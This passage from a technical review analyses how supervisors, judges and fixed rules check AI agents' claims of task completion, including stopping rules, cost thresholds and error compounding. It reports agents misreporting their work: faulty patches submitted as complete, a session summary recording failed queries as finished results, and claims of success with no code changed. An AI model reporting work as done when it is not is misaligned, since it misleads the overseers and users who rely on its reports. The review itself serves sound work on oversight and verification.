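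Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, use the same idea to test rules for stopping. For most of their roughly 6,000 runs of eight open models, they reconstructed the patches by replay:

1. Restore the project to its state before the agent began.
2. Run the agent's recorded commands again in the same order, without calling the model.
3. Save the patch after every command.
4. Run the hidden tests on each distinct patch.
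5. Add up the cost in tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) to that point.

The result is a timeline of cost and correctness for each run, which shows what a stopping rule would have submitted and what it would have saved. This works because a rule that only ends a run doesn't affect anything that happens before it acts. Comparing two endings of the same run also removes most of the random variation between runs. The researchers calculate that detecting a change of 2 percentage points in the share of tasks resolved takes 56 tasks with replay, and 1,184 with fresh runs for each condition.

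The method depends on replaying runs accurately. The final patch matched the recorded one in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that every intermediate patch matched.

A worker can't see the hidden tests, so steps after the first correct patch are wasted only in hindsight. A usable rule has to rely on what is visible during the run, and Yang, Xue and colleagues use the agent's self-tests. A self-test is a command that runs the project's own tests after the agent has changed the code. They study two main stopping rules:

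- **First pass:** stop and submit the current patch the first time a self-test passes.
- **Twice passed:** stop and submit when a self-test passes on exactly the patch that passed the previous successful self-test.

Suppose an agent's tests pass at command 20. The agent then edits the code, and the tests pass at command 25 and again at command 31, with no edits between those two runs. The first-pass rule submits the patch from command 20. The twice-passed rule submits the edited version at command 31.

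Either rule will accept some unfinished work. Hidden tests failed in about 30 percent of the runs in which a self-test passed. But letting the agent continue would seldom have helped. In mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness in which the model works through shell commands, 25 to 34 percent of the runs with a passing self-test passed it with a faulty patch, and only 2 to 6 percent went on to produce a correct one. A supervisor that can call in a person may still gain from rejecting the faulty patches the agent would not have fixed, because these figures count only the agent's own repairs.

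### When stopping early loses solved tasks

The change in the share of resolved tasks when a rule stops runs early is

Δ*Q* = −*r* · *u* · *δ*.

Here *r* is the share of all runs that the rule stops, and *u* is the share of those stopped runs in which the agent would have ended with a different patch if it had continued. The last factor, *δ*, is the net repair per changed patch. It is the number of faulty patches that the later work would have repaired minus the number of correct patches it would have broken, all divided by the number of changed patches. Stopping reduces the number of solved tasks if *δ* is positive and increases it if *δ* is negative.

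SWE-agent is a harness with its own file editor and a review step before submission. When it runs the model Qwen3.6-27B, the twice-passed rule would stop 880 of every 1,000 runs (*r* = 0.88). In 352 of these, the agent would otherwise have changed its patch (*u* = 0.40). Those changes would have added a net total of about 28 solved tasks (*δ* = 0.08), so the rule lowers the solve rate by 2.8 percentage points.

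The same model in mini-SWE-agent had a similar *δ* of 0.07, but it changed its patch after the stopping point in only 10 percent of the stopped runs, and the rule lost just 0.3 points over all the runs. The later changes were about as useful in both harnesses, but SWE-agent made more of them. An operator can measure *r* and *u* from ordinary logs and so learn, before running any hidden tests, how often a rule would cut off further changes. Checking whether those changes are improvements still requires correct answers for at least some tasks.

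The researchers confirmed the saving in a preregistered replication with 386 new runs of Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent. The twice-passed rule cut token costs by 22.8 percent, while the share of resolved tasks fell by 1.0 point. They had decided beforehand to call the rule non-inferior only if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in resolved tasks was no worse than −2 points. The result first met this condition, but the scoring had missed changes that agents had staged in Git (marked for the next commit), so some finished patches looked empty. Correcting this error moved the estimate from 0.0 to −1.0 and the lower end of the interval below −2. The saving holds, but the true loss could exceed 2 points, so non-inferiority is not established.

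The first-pass rule saved slightly more in mini-SWE-agent, 24 to 31 percent depending on the set of tasks, but lost up to 3.9 points. In SWE-agent, the twice-passed rule saved 54.2 percent. Waiting for four passes on the same patch saved 35 and 32 percent on two sets of tasks, with losses of 0.0 and 0.6 points. The stricter rule seems to have been worth the smaller saving in SWE-agent, because agents were still repairing patches after the second pass.

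The results were quite different with other models. Later changes by DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke more patches than they repaired (*δ* was −0.18), so the twice-passed rule raised the share of resolved tasks by 0.9 points while saving 13.5 percent of the cost. The rule never took effect with Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely ran a project's tests and checked its work with its own scripts instead. Counting a successful script as a pass isn't a safe workaround, because it lowered Qwen3.6-27B's share of resolved tasks by 8.7 points when the rule acted on the first success and by 5.7 points when it waited for two.

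### Asking the agent, asking a judge and training the agent

The simplest alternative to a rule is to ask the worker whether it is finished. After Qwen3.6-27B's first passing self-test, Yang, Xue and colleagues asked it whether it would submit its patch now. It agreed in 6 to 7 percent of 439 cases and usually ignored the question and issued another test command. In 61 to 72 percent of the cases where it continued, its patch already passed the hidden tests. Stopping the run when it agreed changed the cost by less than 1 percent. Instructing it at the start of the run to submit as soon as the relevant tests passed reduced the cost by 8.4 percent.

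The history of the run might have biased the model towards continuing its own plan, so the researchers also tried a fresh judge, which was the same model without that history. They gave it the issue, the current patch, and the command and output of the passing test, and stopped the run the first time it judged the task finished. The judge saved 14.0 percent of the cost, after subtracting the cost of its own calls, with a loss of 0.5 points. On the same runs, the twice-passed rule saved 20.8 percent with the same loss. Both results use the scoring from before the correction for staged changes.

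The judge's weakness was false rejects. It told the agent to continue on 160 of the 272 patches that already passed the hidden tests, a false-reject rate of 59 percent per decision. In SWE-agent, the judge saved 32.5 percent and the rule saved 54.2 percent, although the judge lost slightly fewer solved tasks (2.3 points instead of 2.8). The test used only one prompt and one medium-sized open model with extended reasoning switched off, so a stronger judge could well do better. But the result shows that removing the worker's history is not enough to make a model recognise finished work.

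Training the model to stop worked better than asking it to. The researchers took Qwen3.6-27B's own runs on 115 tasks, cut them where the twice-passed rule would have stopped them, and added a submission there. They trained the model on 215 of these examples, along with 896 earlier moments where the right answer was whatever the model had actually done next. On 256 other tasks, with no external rule in place, the trained agent cost 30.0 percent less on average over six training runs. The share of tasks it resolved fell by an average of 1.2 percentage points, with changes in individual training runs ranging from −3.1 to +1.2, so here too the data do not rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

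Control experiments show that the saving depends on the choice of stopping point. Training on the same runs without the added submissions saved nothing. When the researchers put the submissions at random points, the agent learned to give up and resolved only 2.2 percent of its tasks. In SWE-agent, the trained model saved 56.9 percent and lost 3.2 points, close to the rule's own results there. An agent trained this way gets the rule's savings but also makes its mistakes. It also submits without any passing test more often than before, which could mean more false claims for a supervisor to catch.

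### What a strict supervisor pays for

Further work on a correct patch can't make it more correct and may break it. Cim and colleagues found that 1 to 8 percent of the runs that reached a correct patch ended with a faulty one, depending on the model and benchmark. Many more broke the patch and then repaired it, up to 31 percent in one setting. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) found five runs in which the agent produced exactly the reference solution and later destroyed it. All five patches passed the full set of tests when the researchers resubmitted them.

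All these agents continued without being told to. None of the studies shows what happens when a supervisor rejects a correct "done" and sends the worker back. The damage might be greater, because a worker told that its task is unfinished has a reason to change something. In most of Cim and colleagues' settings, agents spent only 2 to 6 percent of their later steps editing the source code. The exception was Seed-OSS-36B, which spent 19 percent on a harder benchmark. It broke and then repaired its correct patch in 17 percent of runs and broke it permanently in 4 percent, but the sample is small because it solved few tasks.

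A strict supervisor therefore causes extra work on every finished task it rejects, and occasionally the correct result is lost. In return, some unfinished tasks get repaired, though how many depends heavily on the worker. Over 386 runs, Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent turned 24 faulty patches into correct ones and broke 3 correct ones between the first passing self-test and the end of the run. Those repairs took about two thirds of the cost of the runs with a passing self-test. Whether they were worth it depends on how much harm a false accept would have done. Sending DeepSeek-V4-Flash back to work on the same evidence would probably have lost more solved tasks than it gained.

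Saving a copy of the patch before sending the worker back limits the damage, provided the supervisor can tell later which version to use. Yang, Xue and colleagues tried a simple form of this, in which the agent runs to the end but submits the last patch that passed a self-test if its later changes never passed one. This added 0.3 points for Qwen3.6-27B in the replication and 2.6 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It saved no money, because the agent still did the extra work.

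## What wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cost

When an airline's agent reports a refund, the supervisor can make two mistakes, which cause different losses. If it accepts the report and the refund doesn't exist, the customer has been misled and the airline must handle a second, angrier case. If it rejects the report and the refund does exist, the case gets an unnecessary second look, and the agent may break something in the meantime. *A* is the loss from a false accept, *R* is the loss from a false reject, and correct decisions are assumed to cause no loss.

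### The acceptance threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the task is finished, given everything the supervisor has read. Accepting is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so it costs (1 − *p*)*A* on average. Rejecting costs *pR* on average. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*A* < *pR*, which means *p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If a false accept is 20 times as bad as a false reject, the threshold for accepting is 20/21, or about 95 percent. If the two are equally bad, it is 50 percent. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so an operator who can't put a price on a missing refund can still estimate how many unnecessary checks they would accept to avoid one. A judge that answers "completed" whenever completion seems more likely than not is using the 50 percent threshold, which is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

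*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) uses similar reasoning to compare whole harnesses. It assigns a value to each verified completion and a loss to each false pass, then calculates how large that loss must be for a stricter harness to pay for itself. Suppose the stricter harness costs 40 cents more per task and, in every hundred tasks, produces one fewer completion and four fewer false passes. If a completion is worth $10, the lost completions add 10 cents per task, bringing the total extra cost to 50 cents. The stricter harness breaks even if each false pass costs $12.50.

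### When a further check is worth its price

The supervisor can also choose VERIFY and gather more evidence, for example by looking up the refund in the payment system. Suppose this check costs *c* and always gives the right answer. Without it, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*A* from accepting or *pR* from rejecting, whichever is smaller. The check is worthwhile if *c* is lower than both, which happens when *p* lies between *c*/*R* and 1 − *c*/*A*. With *A* = 20*R* and *c* = 0.2*R*, that range runs from 20 to 99 percent. Below 20 percent it is better to reject without checking, and above 99 percent it is better to accept without checking.

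The check is most valuable at the acceptance threshold, where it saves *AR*/(*A* + *R*), or 0.95*R* in this example. Even a perfect check never saves more than *R*, the loss from one false reject, however large *A* is, because the supervisor can always avoid *A* by rejecting. This holds only if a rejection averts the harm. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) applies the same value-of-information reasoning, citing Howard (1966) and DeGroot (1970), and adds that a perfect check is worth running at most once, since repeating it reveals nothing new.

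Real checks make mistakes, and a fallible check is useful only if one of its possible verdicts would change the decision. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a version of this for an agent that can act on a stored belief, verify it first, or abstain. In that model, abstaining carries the same penalty whether or not the belief is true. Once the potential harm is too large for the check's accuracy, even a favourable verdict would not make acting worthwhile, so the check is wasted. A perfect verifier has no such cut-off, though using it must still carry a smaller penalty than the needless abstentions it prevents.

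The timing of the supervisor's checks also matters. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested a verifier that compares a coding agent's possible next actions. Using it only while the agent was finishing its work covered 4 percent of steps, cost 1.29 times the baseline and resolved 76.6 percent of tasks. Using it every five steps covered 21 percent of steps and resolved 75.0 percent. The 1.6-point difference is small, but the extra checks did not help.

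### How much an acceptance proves

Before the supervisor has read anything, the natural estimate of *p* is the worker's success rate on similar tasks. Suppose a supervisor accepts 95 percent of finished tasks and 30 percent of unfinished ones, and the worker succeeds 60 percent of the time. Out of 100 tasks, the supervisor accepts 57 of the 60 finished ones and 12 of the 40 unfinished ones, so an accepted task is finished with probability 57/69, or about 83 percent. If the worker succeeds 90 percent of the time, the supervisor accepts 85.5 finished tasks and 3 unfinished ones on average, and the probability rises to about 97 percent.

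This is Bayes' rule, and it is simpler in terms of odds (the chance that the task is finished divided by the chance that it isn't). An acceptance multiplies the odds by 95/30, or about 3.2. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that this ratio limits what a single check can contribute, however the worker produced the result. If *s* is the worker's success rate, *h* the share of finished tasks that the supervisor accepts and *a* its false-accept rate, the supervisor's "done" is good enough to act on when

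*s*/(1 − *s*) × *h*/*a* > *A*/*R*.

With *A* = 20*R*, this supervisor's acceptance justifies closing the case only if the worker succeeds at least 86 percent of the time. For the worker that succeeds 60 percent of the time, the supervisor would need a false-accept rate below about 7 percent. With a false-accept rate of 30 percent, neither verdict would justify closing that worker's cases, so the airline would be paying for a check that can't change its decision.

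The same arithmetic applies to rejections. With the worker that succeeds 90 percent of the time, the supervisor rejects 4.5 finished tasks and 7 unfinished ones per hundred, so 39 percent of its rejections are wrong. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that look for bad citations, likewise reports that a larger share of the models' alarms is false when bad citations are rarer. It concludes that these models are useful mainly where bad citations are common or where a person reviews the alarms.

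Approval from some supervisors is almost no evidence that a task is done. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) had ten models review finished code, half of it wrong, and let them write and run tests. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best at distinguishing correct code from wrong code. It accepted 77 percent of the wrong implementations and rejected 8 percent of the correct ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that the code is correct by about 1.2, which raises a 60 percent chance to 64 percent. GPT-6 Astra was much stricter, but it rejected 58 percent of the correct implementations and still accepted 40 percent of the wrong ones, so its approval is even weaker evidence. The test was hard because the agents that wrote the faulty code had already tested it and submitted it as complete.

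### Errors over many steps

Suppose a job has 20 steps, the worker gets 90 percent of them right, and the supervisor accepts 30 percent of its failures. If every rejected step then gets repaired, 3 percent of steps contain an error that nobody has noticed. The chance that all 20 steps are correct is

0.97^20 ≈ 0.54.

This calculation assumes that errors occur independently, and the results of Cuadron and Gupta's coding runs were close to what independent errors would produce. They built 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. In each chain, an agent built on its own earlier code, and hidden tests graded each submission without telling the agent the result. Depending on the model, 3 to 6 percent of requests failed. Independent errors at those rates would leave 29 to 54 percent of chains free of mistakes, and the measured range was 28 to 56 percent.

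The errors were not independent, though. On the first attempt, all ten models failed on 16 percent of the chains and all ten succeeded on another 16 percent. If the errors were independent, we would expect less than one chain of either kind. One failure also made the next more likely. GPT-6 Astra completed 94 percent of requests when no earlier request was still failing, but only 69 percent when three or more were. Part of the decline arises because hard requests come in clusters. But earlier failures also contribute, since the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when agents started from the developers' own code.

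When one failure makes the next more likely, chains with at least one error turn out worse than you would expect from the simple formula. The chance of a flawless chain stays the same, because it depends only on avoiding the first error.

### Errors over many retries

Retries compound too. As in the earlier example, a 5 percent false-accept rate gives about a 40 percent chance of a false accept over ten failed attempts if the errors are independent. When the worker sometimes succeeds, we need to know whether a right or a wrong attempt gets accepted first. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the answer for independent attempts that continue until one is accepted. The chance of ending with a wrong result is

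*w* / (*g* + *w*),

where *w* is the chance that an attempt is wrong and accepted, and *g* the chance that it is right and accepted.

Suppose a worker gets a hard task right in 10 percent of its attempts, and the supervisor accepts 95 percent of right attempts and 5 percent of wrong ones. Then *g* is 9.5 percent and *w* is 4.5 percent. The loop runs for about seven attempts on average and ends with a wrong result 32 percent of the time. If the supervisor rejects half of the right attempts, *g* falls to 5 percent and the loop ends with a wrong result 47 percent of the time. False rejects in a retry loop therefore lead to false accepts, because each one gives the worker another chance to submit a wrong result that the supervisor accepts.

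Retries also happen mostly on tasks that the worker finds hard, so answers accepted after a retry should be less reliable. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) tested two small models on 72 tasks, using a public check to decide whether to retry. For Ornith, 17 of 54 accepted first answers failed the final tests, as did 8 of 15 answers accepted after a retry. For Gemma, 9 of 49 accepted first answers failed, as did 2 of 13 accepted after a retry. Only Ornith's results fit the expected pattern, and the numbers are too small to show whether it holds generally.

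### When the supervisor repeats its mistakes

A false-accept rate of 30 percent can mean that the supervisor has a 30 percent chance of accepting any unfinished task each time it checks, or that it accepts the same 30 percent of unfinished tasks every time because it consistently misses what is wrong with them. If the errors are random, requiring two acceptances cuts the rate to 9 percent and requiring five cuts it to 0.2 percent. If the supervisor makes the same errors every time, repeated checks leave the rate at 30 percent.

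*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the range between these extremes and shows that blind spots limit what repeated checks can achieve. With the worker that succeeds 60 percent of the time and a supervisor that never rejects finished work, repeated checks can reach at most about 83 percent certainty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) explains that voting can even make wrong acceptances more likely. If a judge accepts a wrong answer 60 percent of the time, a majority of five independent calls accepts it 68 percent of the time.

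Blind spots do less harm than random errors when the supervisor checks the same unfinished work repeatedly. At a 30 percent error rate, ten checks lead to at least one false accept 97 percent of the time if the errors are random, but only 30 percent of the time if they come from blind spots.

### Injected errors in a robot's supervisor

In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) deliberately weakened a robot's supervisor to measure the effect. A planner model reads images and writes short commands such as "put the banana in the bowl", and a controller moves the simulated robot's two arms. When a success detector judges the current command complete, the planner writes the next one. To make the detector as accurate as possible, the researchers gave it the simulator's record of which objects were touching. On long tasks, the robot succeeded 57 percent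 of the time with the detector and 52 percent when the planner instead ran every eight seconds.

The researchers then corrupted the detector's verdicts with a probability of 10, 30 or 50 percent, testing false positives (false accepts) and false negatives (false rejects) separately. At 10 percent, performance rose slightly. At higher rates, false positives reduced performance sharply and false negatives reduced it moderately. Hu and colleagues think the false positives did so much damage because they made the planner move on to a new command too early.

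Much of the difference probably arises because the risk of a false accept compounds with each check. Suppose a command will be checked five times before it finishes. With a 30 percent false-accept rate, it has only a 17 percent chance of running to completion. A 30 percent false-reject rate delays a finished command by less than half a check interval on average. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this short delay depends on the errors being independent. A real detector may keep misjudging the same finished command for a long time, and long delays did considerable harm in their experiments with fixed timers. The study therefore probably understates the harm from false rejects.

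The system could also recover from a false accept. The planner received a new view of the scene each time it took over and could repeat a failed command, which may be why a 10 percent error rate was harmless.

### False alarms in coding chains

Cuadron and Gupta varied a supervisor's errors in a smaller experiment with 100 of their chains. This time the agent worked through all the requests in one continuous conversation, and a chain counted as complete only if every request passed its tests in turn. The supervisor used the hidden tests, so it caught every failure. After each one, it told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. In the noisy versions, the supervisor also sent this message after some randomly chosen correct submissions.

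| Supervisor | GPT-5.6 Sol, chains completed | GPT-6 Astra, chains completed |
|---|---|---|
| None (every claim accepted) | 44% | 49% |
| Perfect | 60% | 64% |
| Rejects 10% of correct submissions | 58% | 64% |
| Rejects 20% | 54% | 58% |
| Rejects 30% | 46% | 61% |
| Rejects 40% | 49% | 53% |
| Rejects 50% | 47% | 53% |

The unsupervised version is equivalent to a supervisor with a false-accept rate of 100 percent, while the noisy versions have a false-accept rate of zero and add only false rejects. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a supervisor catches some failures and misses others, as every real one does. With 100 chains per cell, small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The loss relative to the perfect supervisor on the same chains is statistically clear at false-reject rates of 30 percent and above for GPT-5.6, and 40 percent and above for Astra.

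A single false alarm did little harm. The agents almost always changed something in response, but their code still passed about 98 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 broke correct work after 1.4 percent of false alarms. At the 50 percent setting, it received about seven false alarms per chain. These ended 10 of the 100 chains and took up 34 percent of its model calls.

These results allow a rough estimate of *A* and *R*. If a rejection leads to one more attempt and only the final result matters, *A* (for a false accept) is the chance that another attempt would have repaired the work, and *R* (for a false reject) is the chance that another attempt breaks correct work. GPT-5.6 repaired 28.7 percent of its real failures when told of them, so *A* is about 20 times *R* and the acceptance threshold is about 95 percent. GPT-6 Astra repaired 38.1 percent of its failures and broke 1.7 percent of its correct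 work, so its threshold is about 96 percent.

An agent that completes 44 percent of 20-request chains gets about 96 percent of its requests right. Accepting every submission would therefore give GPT-5.6 nearly the same results as sending every submission back once, which also takes extra model calls. A supervisor helps here only if it can tell right submissions from wrong ones.

The gains were also smaller when each request started in a fresh conversation and completion was judged on the final state of the code. Telling the agent that verification had failed raised GPT-5.6's completion rate by 1.1 points and Astra's by 2.9, but neither gain is distinguishable from zero. Other models benefited more, and the average completion rate across all ten models rose from 51 to 59 percent. False alarms also did more damage in this setting. After one, the agent broke a passing test 3.5 to 11.4 percent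 of the time, presumably because it had to work out again what the code was meant to do.

### An accepted claim becomes a premise

An agent that works for hours eventually fills its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can read at once. Claude Code then condenses the earlier conversation into a summary and continues from that. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes how an unfinished command came to be treated as established fact through such a summary.

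On 11 July 2026, a script in a Claude Code session was sending a series of queries to an outside service. The first two replies appeared on the screen, but a timeout killed the script before it could save them. The script ended with exit code 143, which indicates that something terminated it. The summary nevertheless recorded both queries as completed, with specific results. A new session running a different version of the model took these results as confirmed. So did the researcher, and so did a separate chat in which he or she mentioned them. The output file, when somebody finally opened it, contained 11 attempts, all failed. (The report doesn't explain how these entries got there if the script died before saving anything.)

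The replies on the screen were real, but the summary treated them as safely stored when they had only been seen once. Each later reader had less evidence. The original session had the exit code, the next session had a sentence in a summary, and the chat had only the researcher's word. By then three parties had accepted the claim, but they all relied on the same observation, so their agreement deserved no more weight than a single acceptance.

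This is one incident reported by one heavy user, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) reports a similar case from an experiment in which a coding agent had to remember ten facts. One summary included the claim that the agent had maintained all ten, but none of the facts themselves. A system could avoid the error in the July case by keeping each command's exit code with its output and marking results as unconfirmed if the command ended abnormally.

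### Is a false accept always the worse error?

Bhardwaj and colleagues write that a gate that accepts everything is worse than one that rejects everything, because the first also produces records of completion. Under the costs defined above, whether that is true depends on the worker's success rate and the ratio of *A* to *R*. If the worker succeeds 90 percent of the time, accepting everything costs 0.1*A* per task and rejecting everything costs 0.9*R*, so accepting everything is worse only if *A* is more than nine times *R*. The general case against false accepts also depends on several premises, each of which can be false.

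A false accept is final if the agent has paid the wrong account or deleted a database. It is easier to undo if the work is code under version control, or a draft reply that a person will read before sending. But even reversible errors often remain unless somebody is looking for them. In Cuadron and Gupta's unsupervised runs, only 21 percent of the chains that broke at some point passed every test at the end without anyone telling the agent about the problem.

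**Later work builds on the error.** The coding chains and the session summary support this premise, and an accepted run may also become training data for another model. But the premise applies only to tasks that something else depends on, and no later request depends on the last one in a chain.

**A false reject can turn a right answer into a wrong one.** In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flagged 540 answers as suspect, and a model answered those questions again. Of the flagged answers, 473 (88 percent) were wrong, and the second attempt corrected 58 of them. The other 67 were right, and the second attempt spoiled 50 of them, for a net gain of only 8 correct answers. For GPT-5.6 within a single conversation, though, a false reject led to little more than some extra work.

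Rejecting finished work is also risky when the task has side effects. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), a Qwen model took over an order after another agent had updated the delivery address. The record showed that the update was complete, but the model made it again and then stopped without sending the final report. Setting the same address twice is harmless, but an agent that repeated the $686 refund would pay the customer twice.

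Rejecting a wrong result can lead the worker to repair it. If the worker can't fix the task, sending it back only gives it more chances to get a wrong result past the supervisor. Rejection still helps if the case then goes to a person, because this avoids the harm of a false accept.

We can compare these cases using the same estimate as for GPT-5.6. The table counts only whether the final result is right, so it leaves out extra work and any harm caused by relying on a false "done".

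| Case | Wrong results repaired after rejection | Right results broken after rejection | Accept if chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and Gupta, GPT-5.6 Sol, same conversation | 28.7% | 1.4% | 95% |
| Cuadron and Gupta, Claude Opus 5.5, fresh conversation | 16.8% | 4.5% | 79% |
| *Detection Is Not Enough*, second attempt at a question | 12.3% | 74.6% | 14% |

The figures for Opus come from two separate experiments. Its rate of broken results was 9.5 percent when false alarms were rarer, which would lower the threshold to 64 percent, but the range is still wide. In the question-answering case, a false reject did six times as much damage as a false accept, so the right policy was to keep an answer unless it was very probably wrong.

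The consequences of a wrong acceptance or rejection can differ just as much within a single system. An airline might require 95 percent certainty before it closes a refund case and far less before it accepts a draft reply for an employee to check. One supervisor could handle both if it produced a usable probability and the airline set a separate threshold for each kind of task.

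## Supervisors built from keywords and fixed rules

The simplest supervisors search the worker's text for a word, or its log for an action, and return DONE if they find it. They don't produce a probability, so an operator who wants fewer false accepts has no threshold to adjust and must rewrite the rule. Which cases a rule can judge correctly depends mainly on the evidence it reads, which may be a single word, a whole message or the record of tool calls.

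### Stop words and completion phrases

A stop word is a string that ends the run when it appears in a message. With two stop words, the whole supervisor fits in a few lines:

```
function stop_word(message):
    if "done" in message or "complete" in message:
        return DONE
    return CONTINUE
```

This search also finds "done" inside "abandoned" and "complete" inside "incomplete", so developers usually choose a string that is unlikely to appear by accident. AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building teams of agents, has a TextMentionTermination condition that stops a run when a message contains a given string. Microsoft's *Termination* uses "TERMINATE" and "APPROVE" as examples. AutoGen checks the condition after each agent responds, and Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.conditions* lists an option to search only messages from named agents. AutoGen is now in maintenance mode, and Microsoft's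 *AutoGen* directs new users to a successor.

In the tutorial, one agent writes a haiku about Paris and a second agent, the critic, writes "APPROVE" once the first has addressed its feedback. The keyword match only checks for that word, so the result is only as reliable as the critic's judgement. In one run, the critic withheld approval because it miscounted the five syllables in "Gentle rain whispers" as four.

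The Ralph loop, a plugin for Claude Code, uses a completion phrase chosen by the user. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* explains that when Claude tries to end the session, a script blocks it and feeds the same prompt in again, with all changed files still in place. The loop ends when Claude outputs the phrase or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. A Chinese-language walk-through of the script, *深入解析 Claude Code 的 Ralph Loop Stop Hook*, shows that the phrase must appear inside a promise tag and match the user's text literally.

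The tag prevents most accidental matches. But the script reminds the worker in every round which tagged phrase will stop the loop, so a worker that repeats the reminder in its reply could end the run by mistake. A stuck worker, however, can't end the loop by admitting failure. *Ralph Wiggum Plugin*, a copy of the plugin's instructions, says that exact matching rules out separate phrases for "SUCCESS" and "BLOCKED", and tells users to rely on the round limit as their main safety mechanism.

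The plugin's prompt also forbids the worker to output a false promise, even if it believes the task is impossible. The forum post *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It* objects to this wording and quotes the instruction that the loop continues "until the promise is GENUINELY TRUE". The script cannot check whether the promise is true, so it relies on the worker to be honest and to judge its own work correctly.

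### Patterns over the closing message

A pattern reads the whole closing message and can take account of words that cancel a claim. Advani's two word lists for tau2-bench, one for assertions and one for admissions, work this way. A small version looks like this:

```
claims  = ["is done", "is complete", "successfully"]
denials = ["not", "cannot", "unable", "failed"]

function pattern(message):
    if message contains a claim and no denial:
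        return DONE
    return CONTINUE
```

Advani could exclude messages that matched both lists or neither, but a supervisor has to label them. VERIFY would be safer than DONE or CONTINUE if a further check takes little time or compute.

### Rules over actions

The third kind of rule ignores what the worker wrote and reads the record of tool calls. When the worker stops, the supervisor asks whether it did anything that could have completed the task:

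```
function action_rule(tool_calls):
    for call in tool_calls:
        if call.name in STATE_CHANGING and call.succeeded:
            return DONE
    return RETRY
```

In the case of the missing $686 refund, this rule would reject the claim if the log contained no successful call to a refund function. It would wrongly reject a run in which the airline's policy forbade the refund and the agent correctly changed nothing. An action rule can also check the results of commands, as the twice-passed rule for coding agents does.

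Developers can easily leave out the check that a function call succeeded. The sample code in Microsoft's tutorial stops a run when an agent calls a certain function, but it compares only the function's name and ignores the field that records an error. This is harmless in the tutorial because the function does nothing. If a developer adapted the code to wait for a refund, the run would end even if the payment system had refused the refund.

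### Six hard messages

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a login bug, and each message below ends a separate run. The verdicts follow from the pseudocode above.

| Closing message | True state | Stop word | Pattern | Action rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The fix is not done yet." | Unfinished, code edited | False accept | Correct reject | False accept |
| "Once the tests pass, the task is complete." | Unfinished, code edited | False accept | False accept | False accept |
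| "You asked me to report 'the task is done' at the end. The tests are still running." | Unfinished, code edited | False accept | False accept | False accept |
| "The login bug no longer occurs." | Finished, code edited | False reject | False reject | Correct accept |
| "The bug does not come back. The task is done." | Finished, code edited | Correct accept | False reject | Correct accept |
| "The task is done." | Unfinished, nothing edited | False accept | False accept | Correct reject |

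The pattern rejects the first message because "is not done" doesn't contain the phrase "is done". The list of denials is meant to reject messages such as "I cannot say that the fix is done", but it also wrongly rejects the fifth message, where "not" refers to the bug. A longer list would cause more of these mistakes. The conditional and the quotation are harder to handle because the supervisor has to determine whether the worker is asserting the words or only mentioning them.

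The action rule gives the same verdict on the first five messages because the worker had edited the code in all five cases. It is useful for the sixth, where the worker claims success without changing anything.

AutoGen lets developers combine conditions with AND and OR. If the pattern and the action rule must both be met, the first and last messages no longer cause a false accept, but the conditional and the quotation still do, and both false rejects remain. If meeting either rule is enough, the false rejects disappear, but all four unfinished tasks are accepted as done.

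### When the phrasing changes

A sound rule over actions can still fail if another component has to translate ordinary language into its inputs. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested this with simulated projects such as buying equipment. Over 44 turns, a user requests steps out of order, cancels one and mentions finished ones again. A program tracks the status of every step and marks a step DONE only when the worker produces a receipt with the right completion code and the current order number, so just claiming completion has no effect.

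The strictest version adds an "enforcement gate", which applies rules to the worker's actions but doesn't test the result. It blocks a step if the user has cancelled it, if an earlier step is missing, or if the step is already done and the user hasn't ordered it again. The system also tells the worker each turn whether the requested step is allowed.

To apply the rule, the system must identify which step the user means. It does this with the matcher, a separate call to the same language model that runs the worker, rather than with a keyword search. The matcher also determines whether the user has explicitly ordered a repeat.

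The researchers then changed how the user phrased the requests. The results below are for Qwen3-235B with step-by-step reasoning switched off, on the same 64 projects of 15 steps each. A project counts as a success only if the worker makes no mistake in any turn.

| | Standard phrasing | Reworded requests | Reworded, plus ambiguous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the conversation only | 41% | 50% | 31% |
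| Success with the enforcement rule | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Requests matched to the right step | 100% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The fall from 100 to 78 percent came from a few matching errors. Nearly all involved one change of wording, from "place the main equipment order" to "the major equipment acquisition". The matcher assigned the new phrase to a different equipment step. The system then reported that the step was already done or blocked, so the worker left it out. Without the rule, the same model handled the new wording correctly.

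The matcher interpreted about 19 requests per project. If it got 2.4 percent of them wrong, and the errors were independent and always did damage, they would spoil about 37 percent of projects. The actual loss was smaller, but a component that is rarely wrong can still ruin a fifth of long tasks.

The further fall to 50 percent came instead from added requests that named two available steps without saying which one the user wanted. The worker should have asked, but in 32 of 111 cases it carried out one of the steps. The matcher correctly found no single step, but the rule checked only whether a step was permitted, so it allowed whichever one the worker chose. Even here, success was higher with the rule than without it. The rewording test used one model and one rewriter, so these losses may be larger or smaller in other systems.

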